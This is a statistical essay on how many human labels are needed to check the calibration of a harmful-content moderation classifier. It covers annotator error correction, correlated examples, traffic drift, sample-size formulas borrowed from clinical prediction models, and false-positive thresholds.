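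In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) combine model labels with active testing. They calculate the loss each item would have if the model's label were true, subtract its difference from the average over all items, and apply the LURE weights to the remainder. If the model's labels are good, the remainder is small, so a large weight does less damage. They ran 1,000 trials with up to 500 labels on four regression datasets and two image datasets. Plain active testing was worse than random sampling on the image datasets. The combined method was usually the most accurate, although one version only matched random sampling on one image dataset. The combined method's 90% intervals needed no more labels than the alternatives to reach their stated coverage, and were narrower.

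### From average loss to calibration error

These methods can estimate the Brier score directly because it is an average with one term per message. Fogliato and colleagues tested a squared error that equals the Brier score for two classes. Stratification usually helped with this measure too, though Neyman allocation was again sometimes worse than random sampling. The active-testing studies measured log loss, accuracy or the squared error of numerical predictions, so their evidence about the Brier score is only indirect.

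Labels chosen to estimate the Brier score efficiently may be of little use for measuring calibration. A message scored 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors whether or not it is harmful, so its label can't change the result. The optimal allocation for the Brier score therefore leaves these messages unlabeled, and the team can't check whether half of them are harmful, as they would be if the classifier were calibrated.

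ECE is harder to estimate because it isn't an average over messages. Each bin's gap is an average, so stratified, weighted and prediction-powered estimates of it can be unbiased, but taking the absolute value brings back the upward bias. A practical solution is to use the bins as strata and apply the debiased squared error, weighting each bin by its share of all traffic instead of its share of the labels.

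When the estimate also uses a judge's labels, subtract the variance of the prediction-powered gap. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of the harmful messages and 90% of the harmless ones in the top group. Combining its labels on all 1,000 messages with 107 human labels would narrow the margin of error from 9 percentage points to about 7.

The best allocation also changes, because the noise in ECE depends on the sum of N_h S_h/√n_h. This sum is lowest when n_h is proportional to (N_h S_h)^(2/3), which gives about 260, 603 and 2,137 labels when the three groups are the bins.

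There is much less work on calibration error than on average loss. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines calibration with prediction-powered estimates, but it recalibrates the scores to estimate a mean more precisely. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) uses a Bayesian model to estimate the accuracy or ECE of each group of items, and chooses which group to label next based on the results so far.

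*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate ECE from few labels when several classifiers have scored the same items. The method models how the scores are distributed within each class, fitting this model to the labeled and unlabeled items together. It then uses the model to sample labels for the unlabeled items and computes ECE from the real and sampled labels. On five tasks, including toxic comment detection, 20 labeled and 1,000 unlabeled items gave an ECE within 1.9 percentage points of the reference value on average. Matching that accuracy with labeled items alone would have taken about 539 of them.

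Part of that advantage probably exists because ordinary ECE is mostly noise with 20 labels. The method also depends on its model of the scores. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) used an earlier version of the idea to estimate precision-recall curves with a single classifier and as few as 10 labels. When Shanmugam and colleagues used that version to estimate ECE, its errors were too large to fit on their chart. If all the classifiers give high scores to the same harmless messages, unlabeled data can't reveal the mistake.

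The sample would also have to be much larger for rare harm. At a base rate of 0.1%, 1,020 messages contain about one harmful message, too few to model how harmful messages score. An error of 1.9 percentage points would be 19 times the base rate.

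## Errors that more labels do not remove

The sample sizes so far are valid only if every label is correct, the labeled messages are independent, and they resemble the messages the classifier will score later. If any of these conditions fails, extra labels only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong value.

### Wrong labels

Suppose 0.1% of messages are harmful, and annotators correctly label 90% of the harmful messages and 99% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 messages, they label 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones as harmful. The labels therefore put the rate of harmful messages at about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the messages labeled harmful are harmless.

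Let a be the chance that annotators mark a harmless message as harmful, and b the chance that they mark a harmful one. At a score where the true share of harmful messages is q, the share they mark is

a + (b − a)q

When annotators have a = 0.01 and b = 0.9, a perfectly calibrated classifier seems to underestimate harm at low scores and overestimate it at high ones. Only 72% of messages scored 0.8 appear harmful, an error of 8 percentage points. The relative error is far larger at low scores. In the earlier example of a million messages, the low-scoring group contained 140 harmful messages, but these annotators would mark about 10,000 as harmful.

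If three such annotators made independent errors, their majority vote would mark only 0.13% of messages, and 23% of those marks would be wrong. But a medical question about overdoses that misleads one annotator may well mislead the others. Hanada and Futami (2026) point out in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that neither voting nor a larger test set removes this bias in general.

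### Correcting labels with a double-labeled subset

If experts relabel some of the messages, the team can estimate a and b and solve for the true share:

corrected share = (marked share − a) / (b − a)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends when a language model does the labeling. In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89 gives back 0.1%.

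The correction is far less precise than this suggests, because the team has to estimate *a*. With 10,000 ordinary labels and expert labels on 1,000 harmless messages, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 0.37 percentage points, almost four times the base rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which one of the two error rates came from only three labels and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

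When harm is rare, it takes much less work for experts to recheck only the messages marked as harmful. About 109 of 10,000 messages would be marked this way, and rechecking them all removes the false alarms. The team still has to allow for the roughly one harmful message that the annotators missed.

The correction works better among high-scoring messages. Suppose half the messages in the top group are harmful. The team has ordinary labels on 400 messages from this group, and both ordinary and expert labels on another 200, 100 of which are harmful.

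| Estimate of the harmful share | Bias | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ordinary labels, uncorrected | −4.5 points | ±4.9 points |
| 200 expert labels alone | 0 | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0 | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 0 | ±4.7 points |

The last row uses the prediction-powered formula given earlier, with the best λ and with the ordinary labels in place of a model's labels. It uses the same data as the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is barely better than the expert labels alone.

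*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also found prediction-powered estimates more stable than Rogan-Gladen estimates, whose variance grows as 1/(b − a)². This makes Rogan-Gladen estimates very unreliable when annotators are poor. When one language model judged another's answers to biology questions, b − a was only 0.09, which magnifies errors elevenfold. Fiedler warns against measuring the error rates once and reusing them for different models. In one real comparison, doing so led to a confident conclusion that the better of two models was worse.

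Hanada and Futami correct calibration error by replacing each label with (label − a)/(b − a). In the example, a harmful mark becomes 1.11 and a harmless one −0.011, and these values have the right average in every bin. The method assumes annotators' error rates are the same at every score. Annotators probably make more mistakes on borderline messages, which tend to get middling scores, so a team should measure the error rates separately in each score range.

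Recalibrating on uncorrected labels can make calibration worse. Hanada and Futami simulated unreliable annotators on four tabular datasets and used the annotators' averaged labels for Platt scaling. This raised the ECE, measured against the original labels, on all four datasets. On one, ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.123, while Platt scaling on corrected labels lowered it to 0.024.

### How often annotators agree

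Papers on safety datasets often report agreement between annotators instead of error rates. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it depends heavily on the base rate. If two annotators have the error rates above and err independently, they agree on 90% of the messages in a half-harmful benchmark, with a kappa of 0.80. On traffic where 0.1% of messages are harmful, they agree on 98%, but kappa is only 0.07. A high kappa on a balanced benchmark therefore does not guarantee good labels on real traffic.

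People can agree well when the cases are fairly clear. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied a written safety policy to chatbots' responses, mostly to jailbreak attacks. Their kappa averaged 0.79 and ranged from 0.48 to 1 across datasets. Agreement was lower in *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), which selected prompts that a classifier had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Kappa was 0.55, and the new labels matched those in the original dataset, WildGuardMix, for only 72% of prompts. These prompts are harder than most, but prompts like them fill the middle bins of a reliability diagram.

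Language models sometimes agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), kappa was 0.71 between a model and human annotators and 0.76 between humans. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), the corresponding figures for judging models' written reasoning were 0.71 and 0.62. Both studies used 90 examples or fewer, so the differences could be due to chance.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's labels on counseling dialogues with those of two experts. Agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was below 0.4, probably because most of the dialogues were harmful. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of automated safety judges. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), models are better at recognizing violent content than harmful advice in regulated fields such as finance. A team that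 uses a model to label messages should therefore measure the model's error rates for each type of harm.

### When annotators disagree about the policy

Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misunderstandings of the task from ambiguous policies and differences in values. The study used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user said, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy didn't specify whether that was acceptable. Better instructions can prevent the first problem, but the second requires someone to decide what the policy should be.

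Detailed instructions don't guarantee agreement either. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used Instagram comments that annotators had graded as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, following a rubric with examples. All five annotators chose the same grade for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in the main analysis. They would probably have agreed more often if they had only had to choose between harmful and harmless.

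A team has to decide whether its scores should predict the majority vote, the share of annotators who consider a message harmful, or an expert's ruling. The first two can differ a lot:

| Share who consider the message harmful | Chance that a majority of three does | Majority of five | Majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1 |
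| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |

If 70% of annotators would call each message scored 0.7 harmful, the score matches that share exactly. But a majority of five randomly chosen annotators would call such a message harmful about 84% of the time, so the score is 14 points too low for the majority label. If annotators instead agreed unanimously that 70% of those messages were harmful and the rest harmless, 0.7 would match both the average share and the rate of harmful majority labels.

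Expert labels can shift the calibration curve in either direction. Oesterling and colleagues give examples of responses that experts labeled safe but some raters considered unsafe. A classifier calibrated to those raters would appear to overestimate harm when tested against the experts' labels.

The share of votes also differs from the probability that an expert would call the message harmful, as *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains for multiple-choice questions. If five annotators make independent errors at the earlier rates and 0.1% of messages are harmful, then by Bayes' rule a message with two harmful votes has a 0.8% chance of being harmful, and one with three has an 88% chance.

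Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that calibration to the majority is theoretically unsound when people inherently disagree. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, give an artificial example in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one of three groups of items. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels cut the ECE against those labels from 0.033 to 0.011, but raised the ECE against individual annotators' labels from 0.063 to 0.096.

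These arguments are strongest when the score is meant to describe what people think. If a company has a written policy and reviewers who apply it, the reviewers' ruling determines what happens to a message, so the score should predict that ruling. Test labels should come from those reviewers or from people whose error rates, measured against the reviewers' rulings, are known.

If the target is the share of annotators who would assign a given label to a message, one randomly chosen annotator per message is enough. Tao and colleagues found that recalibrating with one annotation per item worked as well as recalibrating with the full distribution of votes. Five annotations of one message provide less information than one annotation of each of five messages, because annotations of the same message are correlated.

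### Dependent examples

The same problem arises with variants of one prompt or turns of one conversation. If a classifier misjudges one variant, it will probably misjudge the others too. The correction given earlier for prompts that share a template applies to any such groups. It divides the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. *GYROval* (2026) credits this correction to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

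With 2,000 labels in 100 groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The labels are worth only 2,000/4.8, or about 417 independent ones. Adding more variants to the same groups hardly helps:

| Labels | Groups | Labels per group | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,667 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 417 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 490 |
| Unlimited | 100 | Unlimited | 500 |

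The correlation that matters for calibration is between the residuals (label minus score) of examples in the same bin. Variants of a prompt often get similar scores, so they tend to share a bin. If each group of 20 variants falls into a single bin, the null ECE for 2,000 labels, 15 equal-mass bins and v = 0.15 rises from 0.027 to about 0.059.

The debiased squared error doesn't fix this, because it subtracts only the noise that independent labels would produce. A perfectly calibrated classifier would still appear to have a root-mean-square gap of about 0.065. An analyst can avoid this bias by multiplying together only residuals from different groups, since their noise is independent.

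To get a confidence interval for an average, such as the harmful share in a bin, the team can resample whole groups:

1. Draw 100 groups at random from the original 100, with replacement.
2. Keep every label in each group, and count a group twice if it comes up twice.
3. Recompute the estimate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines resampling by group with a correction for labeling errors. Each of its 10,000 repetitions resampled 82 scientific papers, along with all their pairs of review comments, and redrew the labeling model's error rates. The intervals therefore include uncertainty from both the sample of papers and the error rates. For ECE, resampling groups has the same upward bias as the ordinary bootstrap.

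For simple averages, a formula can replace resampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adds a term to the usual variance, built from the products of deviations from the mean for examples in the same group. Both methods need enough groups, and *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50. It warns that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only the intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

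### Testing a recalibration on the labels that fitted it

If a team recalibrates its classifier by histogram binning and then measures ECE on the same labels with the same bins, the ECE is exactly zero, because every score now equals the observed share of harmful messages in its bin.

The recalibrated scores still contain sampling error. With 1,000 labels, 15 bins and v = 0.15, each score differs from its bin's true share by 0.038 on average, which is the null ECE for that sample. On 1,000 fresh labels, the expected ECE would be about 0.054, because the new labels add their own sampling error.

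Platt scaling is less prone to this because it fits only two numbers. If a logistic curve has the right shape, the average error from fitting it to 1,000 labels is roughly 0.014. But on the labels used for fitting, the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope will both be exactly 1, so neither is evidence that the recalibration worked.

A team with few labels can use cross-fitting. It splits the labels into five parts, fits the recalibration on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as test data. Variants of the same prompt have to stay in the same part. Bisharat and colleagues likewise keep each Instagram thread in one part, so that no model is tested on a thread it was trained on.

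### When the traffic changes

Labeling more of the old traffic doesn't show whether a classifier is calibrated on new kinds of messages. Suppose flagged messages have an average score of 0.85 and 85% of them are harmful. Then messages about a newly popular game come to make up 20% of those flagged, with the same average score. If 30% of these are harmful, the harmful share of all flagged messages falls to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 30%, or 74%. An earlier test with 1,200 labels would have had a margin of error of only 2 points, but the scores are now 11 points too high on average. The base-rate correction doesn't fix this, because the messages themselves have changed.

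In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested how well calibration carries over to unfamiliar data. They trained models to predict whether a guard model's decision was correct, using 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks and ordinary prompts. They held out each dataset in turn and drew the training data from the other twelve, which always contained more than 40,000 labeled examples.

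The best average ECE on the held-out datasets was 0.206, for a fine-tuned Phi-4 model that judged the decisions of GPT-OSS Safeguard. Assuming that every decision was correct gave 0.307. Sampling noise can't explain an error as large as 0.206, because even for the smallest dataset, with 400 examples, the null ECE would be about 0.05 with the study's ten bins and v = 0.15.

The same model's scores were more reliable for ranking decisions. Their AUROC was 0.78, meaning a correct decision got a higher score than an incorrect one about 78% of the time. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose which decisions to check, but not to estimate how many are correct.

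The models predicted whether a guard was right, so the result doesn't directly measure the calibration of harm scores. The test was also severe, because some of the held-out datasets contained only harmful or only benign prompts, whereas real traffic usually changes more gradually. The figures are for raw scores, so recalibration might have reduced the error somewhat.

The experiment compared datasets instead of following traffic over time, so it doesn't show how quickly a calibration estimate goes out of date. That depends on how fast the gap between scores and outcomes can grow. Suppose a team tolerates a gap of 5 points, and its last test found no gap, with a margin of error of 3 points. If the gap can grow by 1 point a month, the estimate is good for two months.

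A team can measure its own rate of change by labeling a small sample of flagged messages every week. With 50 labels a week, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 85% to 74% after about a week and a half. Detecting a drop to 80% with the same probability would take about seven weeks. These times assume a single test with a 5% false alarm rate, so a team that tests every week needs a stricter cutoff.

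An update to the classifier or the chatbot it monitors, or a revision of the policy, calls for a new test immediately. A shift in the distribution of scores is another warning sign, but calibration can change even when the distribution is stable. A new attack that the classifier mistakes for ordinary chat would hardly affect the distribution, so the team also needs to keep labeling some low-scoring messages.

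## Calculating the number of labels for a given claim

Medical researchers have studied this question longest because they test risk models on new patients before doctors rely on them. They measure the size of such a test in events, meaning patients who had the disease or outcome. For a safety classifier, an event is a message labeled harmful.

### Rules of thumb from medicine

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, used the records of over 2 million British patients to test six models that predict heart disease or diabetes. They drew 10,000 random samples at each of twelve sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events (patients who developed the predicted disease), and compared the results with those from the full records. They recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. An earlier review had found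 that just under half of published tests used fewer than 100. One test had a single event, and its published result was perfect ranking with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00.

The rule is less reliable for calibration curves. One of the six models overestimated heart disease risk for the women it placed at highest risk, and even samples with 1,000 events, or about 27,000 women, underestimated that error. For three of the other models, 100 events were enough to estimate the curve accurately.

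Another rule is to collect 200 events and 200 non-events before drawing a calibration curve. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) showed by simulation in *External validation of clinical prediction models* that even this can be too few. When a model predicted a similar risk for nearly everyone, the 95% interval for the calibration slope was more than 1 wide, even with about 500 events. In a more typical example, a model for deep vein thrombosis with a base rate of 22%, the interval averaged 0.33 wide with 200 events. Narrowing it to 0.2 required 2,430 patients, of whom 531 had a thrombosis.

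A calculation can also give a number below 100. Palazón-Bru, Folgado-de la Rosa and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems*, chose 69 events for a score that predicts death in intensive care. They simulated smoothed calibration curves and looked for the sample size at which an index of miscalibration fell below a cutoff. Different cutoffs gave between 42 and 430 events, and they picked 69 by inspecting the plots. The answer depended on how much error they would accept, which a fixed rule doesn't specify.

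### The average score

The observed-to-expected ratio has the simplest formula. Let π be the base rate and n the number of random labels. The observed share of harmful messages has a standard error of √(π(1 − π)/n). A small change in that share changes its logarithm by the same amount divided by π, so

standard error of ln(observed/expected) = √((1 − π)/(nπ))

The product nπ is the expected number of events. When harm is rare, 1 − π is nearly 1, and the standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. The 95% interval then runs from the ratio divided by a certain factor to the ratio multiplied by it:

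| Events | Factor | Random labels at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.86 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 1.10 | 400,000 |

The formula treats the expected number as known, which is right if the team averages the scores of all its traffic. If the team averages only the scores of the labeled messages, it needs somewhat fewer labels, because a sample with many high scores usually includes more harmful messages too, so part of the chance variation cancels in the ratio.

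### Slope, ranking and net benefit

Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, replaced the rules of thumb with four calculations, one each for the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration slope, the c statistic and net benefit. The researcher chooses how wide the 95% interval may be for each measure, calculates the sample size needed for that width, and uses the largest of the four sample sizes.

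For a calibrated classifier, the formula for the slope simplifies to

standard error of the slope = 1/√(n × v × s²)

where v is the average of p(1 − p) and s² is the variance of the scores' log-odds, with each message weighted by its p(1 − p). This explains why the spread of scores matters so much. Suppose half of all messages are harmful, and a calibrated classifier scores half of them 0.4 and half 0.6. Estimating its slope to within 0.15 takes about 4,300 labels. If the two scores are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, it takes about 390. As with any fitted line, points that are far apart determine the slope better than points that are close together.

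The c statistic is another name for AUROC, the chance that a harmful message scores higher than a harmless one. Its standard error is

√{c(1 − c) × [1 + (n/2 − 1) × ((1 − c)/(2 − c) + c/(1 + c))] / (n²π(1 − π))}

Net benefit measures how useful the classifier is at a threshold t. It counts the harmful messages caught and subtracts the false alarms, each weighted by t/(1 − t). Dividing by the base rate gives the standardized version, which is 1 for a perfect classifier:

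recall − false positive rate × (1 − π)/π × t/(1 − t)

Riley and colleagues apply all four criteria to the covid-19 model described earlier, which predicts whether patients admitted to hospital will deteriorate. They assume that the model is well calibrated, that 43% of patients deteriorate and that the c statistic is 0.77. They approximate the distribution of predicted risks by matching a curve to a published histogram.

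| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| c statistic | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardized net benefit at a threshold of 0.1 | 0.2 | 38 | 16 |
| Standardized net benefit at a threshold of 0.3 | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients. The printed line of code sets the width for the ratio to 0.12, which would require about 1,400 patients, so anyone who copies it would need to change that number. The 407 in the last row of the table is also doubtful, because *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* repeats it in the text but lists 278 in a table, and recalculating from the stated inputs gives about 280. Neither discrepancy changes the total of 949.

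The slope often determines the sample size. It did for the thrombosis model and for a model of mechanical heart valve failure, which happens to 1.8% of patients. The valve model needed at least 9,835 patients, including 177 events.

### When the inputs are uncertain

All these formulas require numbers that the researcher doesn't have yet. Riley and colleagues consider the distribution of predicted risks the hardest to specify, and suggest a pilot study if no earlier data are available. A moderation team already has this distribution because its classifier has scored every message. The team can therefore calculate v and s² from its logs before labeling anything, assuming the scores are calibrated.

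For researchers without such data, Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, derived shortcuts that use only the base rate and the c statistic. For the slope of a calibrated model, the shortcut is

n = (1/SE²) × [1/(2π(1 − π)z²) + 2]

where SE is the desired standard error and z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability c. Better ranking reduces the requirement a great deal. At a base rate of 10% and a standard error of 0.15, Pavlou and colleagues calculate that a model with a c statistic of 0.64 needs 202 events, and one with 0.8 needs 51.

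The shortcut underestimates the number of labels needed when the classifier ranks examples very well. In simulations, it fell short by up to 27% at a c statistic of 0.85 and 40% at 0.9. It uses the precision of a method that assumes normally distributed log-odds, but the slope comes from logistic regression, which doesn't make that assumption and is less precise. Good safety classifiers often have c statistics above 0.9, so a team should use the full formula.

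In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) replace each fixed input with a range of plausible values. Their program draws a base rate, a c statistic, a slope and an average calibration error from these ranges, simulates a study and records how wide its intervals are. After thousands of repetitions, the researcher can choose a sample size that makes the intervals narrow enough in 90% of the simulated studies. The standard formulas give a sample size at which the average study just meets the target width, so many real studies will miss it.

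For the covid-19 model, this raised the requirement from 1,056 patients to 1,181. (The 1,056 differs from 949 because the inputs were slightly different.) Without the criterion for the slope, 522 patients would be enough. Going from 522 to 1,181 would add only 8.8% to the expected gain in net benefit, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues settle on 522. That is reasonable if the only question is whether doctors should use the model at one threshold, but less so if people will read the scores as probabilities.

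When harm is rare, the base rate is often the most uncertain input. Estimating the average to within 20% takes about 5,700 random labels if 2% of messages are harmful and 23,000 if 0.5% are. A team can avoid guessing the base rate by labeling random messages until it has found about 115 harmful ones, since the precision depends almost entirely on that number.

These calculations apply to one fixed version of a model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that the usual intervals ignore how much the model would have changed with different training data. In their case study, this variation accounted for 78% of the total uncertainty about the slope and 12% of the total uncertainty about the Brier score. A company that deploys one fixed classifier can use the usual intervals, but it can't use them to predict how well the next retrained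 version will be calibrated.

### One moderation classifier, six claims

Suppose 1% of messages are harmful, and a well-calibrated classifier has a c statistic of 0.96. (The log-odds of its scores are normally distributed among harmful and among harmless messages, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each group.) It gives 0.2% of messages a score above 0.7, and those messages have an average score of 0.85. This table shows how many labels the team needs for each claim, first with random sampling and then if it chooses messages by score:

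| Claim | Random labels | Chosen by score |
|---|---|---|
| The average score is within 20% of the base rate | 11,400 | 2,400 |
| The slope is within 0.15 | 6,200 | 390 |
| The harmful share of flagged messages is within 5 points | 95,000 | 200 |
| Among messages scored above 0.1, the root-mean-square gap is below 0.05 | 74,000 | 1,450 |
| The curve is within 5 points in each tenth of the score range | 940,000 | 5,100 |
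| The calibration error for all traffic is below 0.05 | 160 | no saving |

For the average, the interval must extend by a factor of 1.2 in each direction. The standard error of the logarithm must then be ln(1.2)/1.96, or 0.093, so the formula gives 99/0.093², or about 11,400 labels, including 114 events. The 2,400 in the last column is the fewest labels that stratified sampling could need, with many narrow groups and the ideal number of labels in each.

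Estimating the slope takes fewer random labels here than estimating the average, unlike in the medical examples, because the log-odds are so spread out. Pavlou and colleagues' shortcut would have given only 3,100 labels, half of what the team needs, even though these scores fit its assumption of normality exactly. In the last column, the 390 labels would be split between messages scored about 0.08 and messages scored about 0.92. This split is the most efficient if the curve has the shape assumed in estimating the slope, but it wouldn't show whether the curve bends between those scores, so in practice a team should spread its labels out more.

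The saving is largest for the claim about flagged messages. Labeling 200 flagged messages is enough to estimate a single proportion near 0.85, but a random sample would need 95,000 messages to include that many flagged ones. The 11,400 random labels for the average include only about 24 flagged messages, which gives a margin of 14 points for this claim. The medical rule of 200 events would require 20,000 random labels, which would include 41 flagged messages and give a margin of 11 points. A team that acts on high scores could therefore meet the medical rule and still have only a rough estimate of how accurate those scores are.

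The label counts for the root-mean-square gap come from the earlier test for showing that a classifier is well calibrated, with 15 equal-mass bins and an 80% chance of success. The team needs 1,450 labels if there is no true gap, and about 3,450 if the true gap is 0.03.

For the whole curve, the team divides the score range into ten equal bins and requires all ten intervals to hold at once. The bin from 0.6 to 0.7 determines how many randomly sampled messages the team must label, because fewer than one message in a thousand falls in it. The requirement is nearly meaningless in the lowest bin, where only 0.4% of messages are harmful and a margin of 5 percentage points is more than ten times the true rate. A calibration band would require far more labels.

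The last claim is easy to establish because a limit of 0.05 means little when harm is rare. The gap between a score and the true rate is never larger than their sum, so the average gap can't exceed the average score plus the base rate. The average score is 1%, so if the base rate is below 4%, the calibration error must be below 0.05, however the classifier scores individual messages. A random sample of 160 labels has roughly an 80% chance of containing at most two harmful messages, which is few enough to show that the base rate is below 4%.

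### Planning by simulation

Many measures have no formula for the required sample size, especially if the team chooses messages by score or has imperfect labels. Snell and colleagues recommend simulating the study instead. A moderation team could adapt their method like this:

1. Take the classifier's scores from the logs.
2. Assume a true calibration curve. Perfect calibration is a natural start, followed by a curve with a slope of 0.8.
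3. Choose a sample size, and draw that many scores in the same way as the team would choose messages to label.
4. Give each one a label that is harmful with the probability on the assumed curve. If annotators make mistakes, change some labels at their estimated error rates.
5. Run the planned analysis on these labels and record whether it meets the target, such as an interval narrower than 0.1.
6. Repeat at least 500 times and calculate how often the analysis succeeds.
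7. Increase or reduce the sample size until it succeeds in 80% or 90% of the simulations.

In their own version, Snell and colleagues adjust the sample size until the average interval is narrow enough. Counting successes is stricter and also works for claims that the error is below some limit.

The curve chosen in step 2 can raise or lower the number of labels needed. For the thrombosis model, Snell and colleagues found that estimating the slope would take 2,430 patients if the true slope was 1 and 1,900 if it was 0.8. Assuming perfect calibration is therefore cautious when the goal is a narrow interval, but it can give too few labels when the goal is to show that the error is below a limit, because a classifier close to the limit needs many more.

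Simulation also helps when nobody knows how narrow an interval for the slope needs to be. Riley and colleagues suggest simulating 100 or 200 studies of the planned size and drawing all their calibration curves on one plot. These are the results for the covid-19 model:

| Patients | Events | Spread of the curves in most regions |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
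| 949 | 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

They judge that the improvement in the last row would hardly justify recruiting more than twice as many patients. A moderation team should look mainly at the spread of the curves near its own threshold, where it may be much wider than elsewhere if the sample is random.

### Ten harm categories

Many classifiers give separate scores for categories such as violence, self-harm and fraud. If the 1% of messages that are harmful are split equally among ten categories, each category has a base rate of 0.1%. Estimating the average to within 20% in each category takes about 115,000 randomly sampled, labeled messages, ten times as many as for harm overall. The same sample can serve all ten categories if reviewers check each message against every category.

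Real categories are rarely the same size, and the rarest one determines the total. A category that accounts for one message in 10,000 would need about 1.2 million labels on randomly sampled messages. As with the bins of a reliability diagram, 95% confidence that all ten intervals hold at once requires more labels. With equally common categories, the total rises from 115,000 to about 237,000.

For claims about flagged messages, each category has its own set of messages to label, so the team needs about 200 labels for each of the ten categories, or 2,000 in total. If all ten intervals have to hold at once, the total rises to about 4,000, which is still far fewer than random sampling requires.

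A team that can label only the original 11,400 randomly sampled messages would find about 11 harmful messages per category, so each category's ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.8.

### Choosing a threshold for false positives

Some teams only need a threshold that flags at most, say, 1% of harmless messages, and don't need probabilities. Researchers often call the examples used to set this threshold a calibration set, but the scores don't have to be calibrated, because only their order matters. If every score were halved, the threshold would halve too and flag the same messages.

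Setting a threshold for a target false positive rate requires only harmless examples. With 10,000 of them and a target of 0.1%, the team sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The true false positive rate will differ from 0.1% because the tenth-highest score varies from sample to sample. *FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting swapped image generators, gives the exact distribution. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m independent scores, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters r and m + 1 − r. With 10,000 harmless examples, the central 95% range is 0.05% to 0.17% for a target of 0.1%, and 0.37% to 0.65% for a target of 0.5%, which uses the fiftieth-highest score.

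The relative uncertainty is about 1/√r, so it depends on the number of false positives above the threshold, just as the uncertainty of the average depends on the number of events. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this to a classifier that detects whether the ideas in a document came from an AI. They set a threshold only if they expect at least 25 false positives above it, so their 80,000 human-written documents support a target false positive rate as low as about 0.03%, and the 10,000 documents in each of eight formats support a target as low as 0.25%. With 25 expected false positives, the true rate will usually be between 35% below the target and 43% above it.

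By that rule, a 1% target takes 2,500 harmless examples. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which uses language-model classifiers to decide whether to allow an action, recommends at least 1,000 for the same target. That leaves a range of about 0.5% to 1.7% for the actual false positive rate. With 100 examples, the average false positive rate in its experiments was below the target, but the beta distribution implies that about 37% of individual thresholds would have a rate above it.

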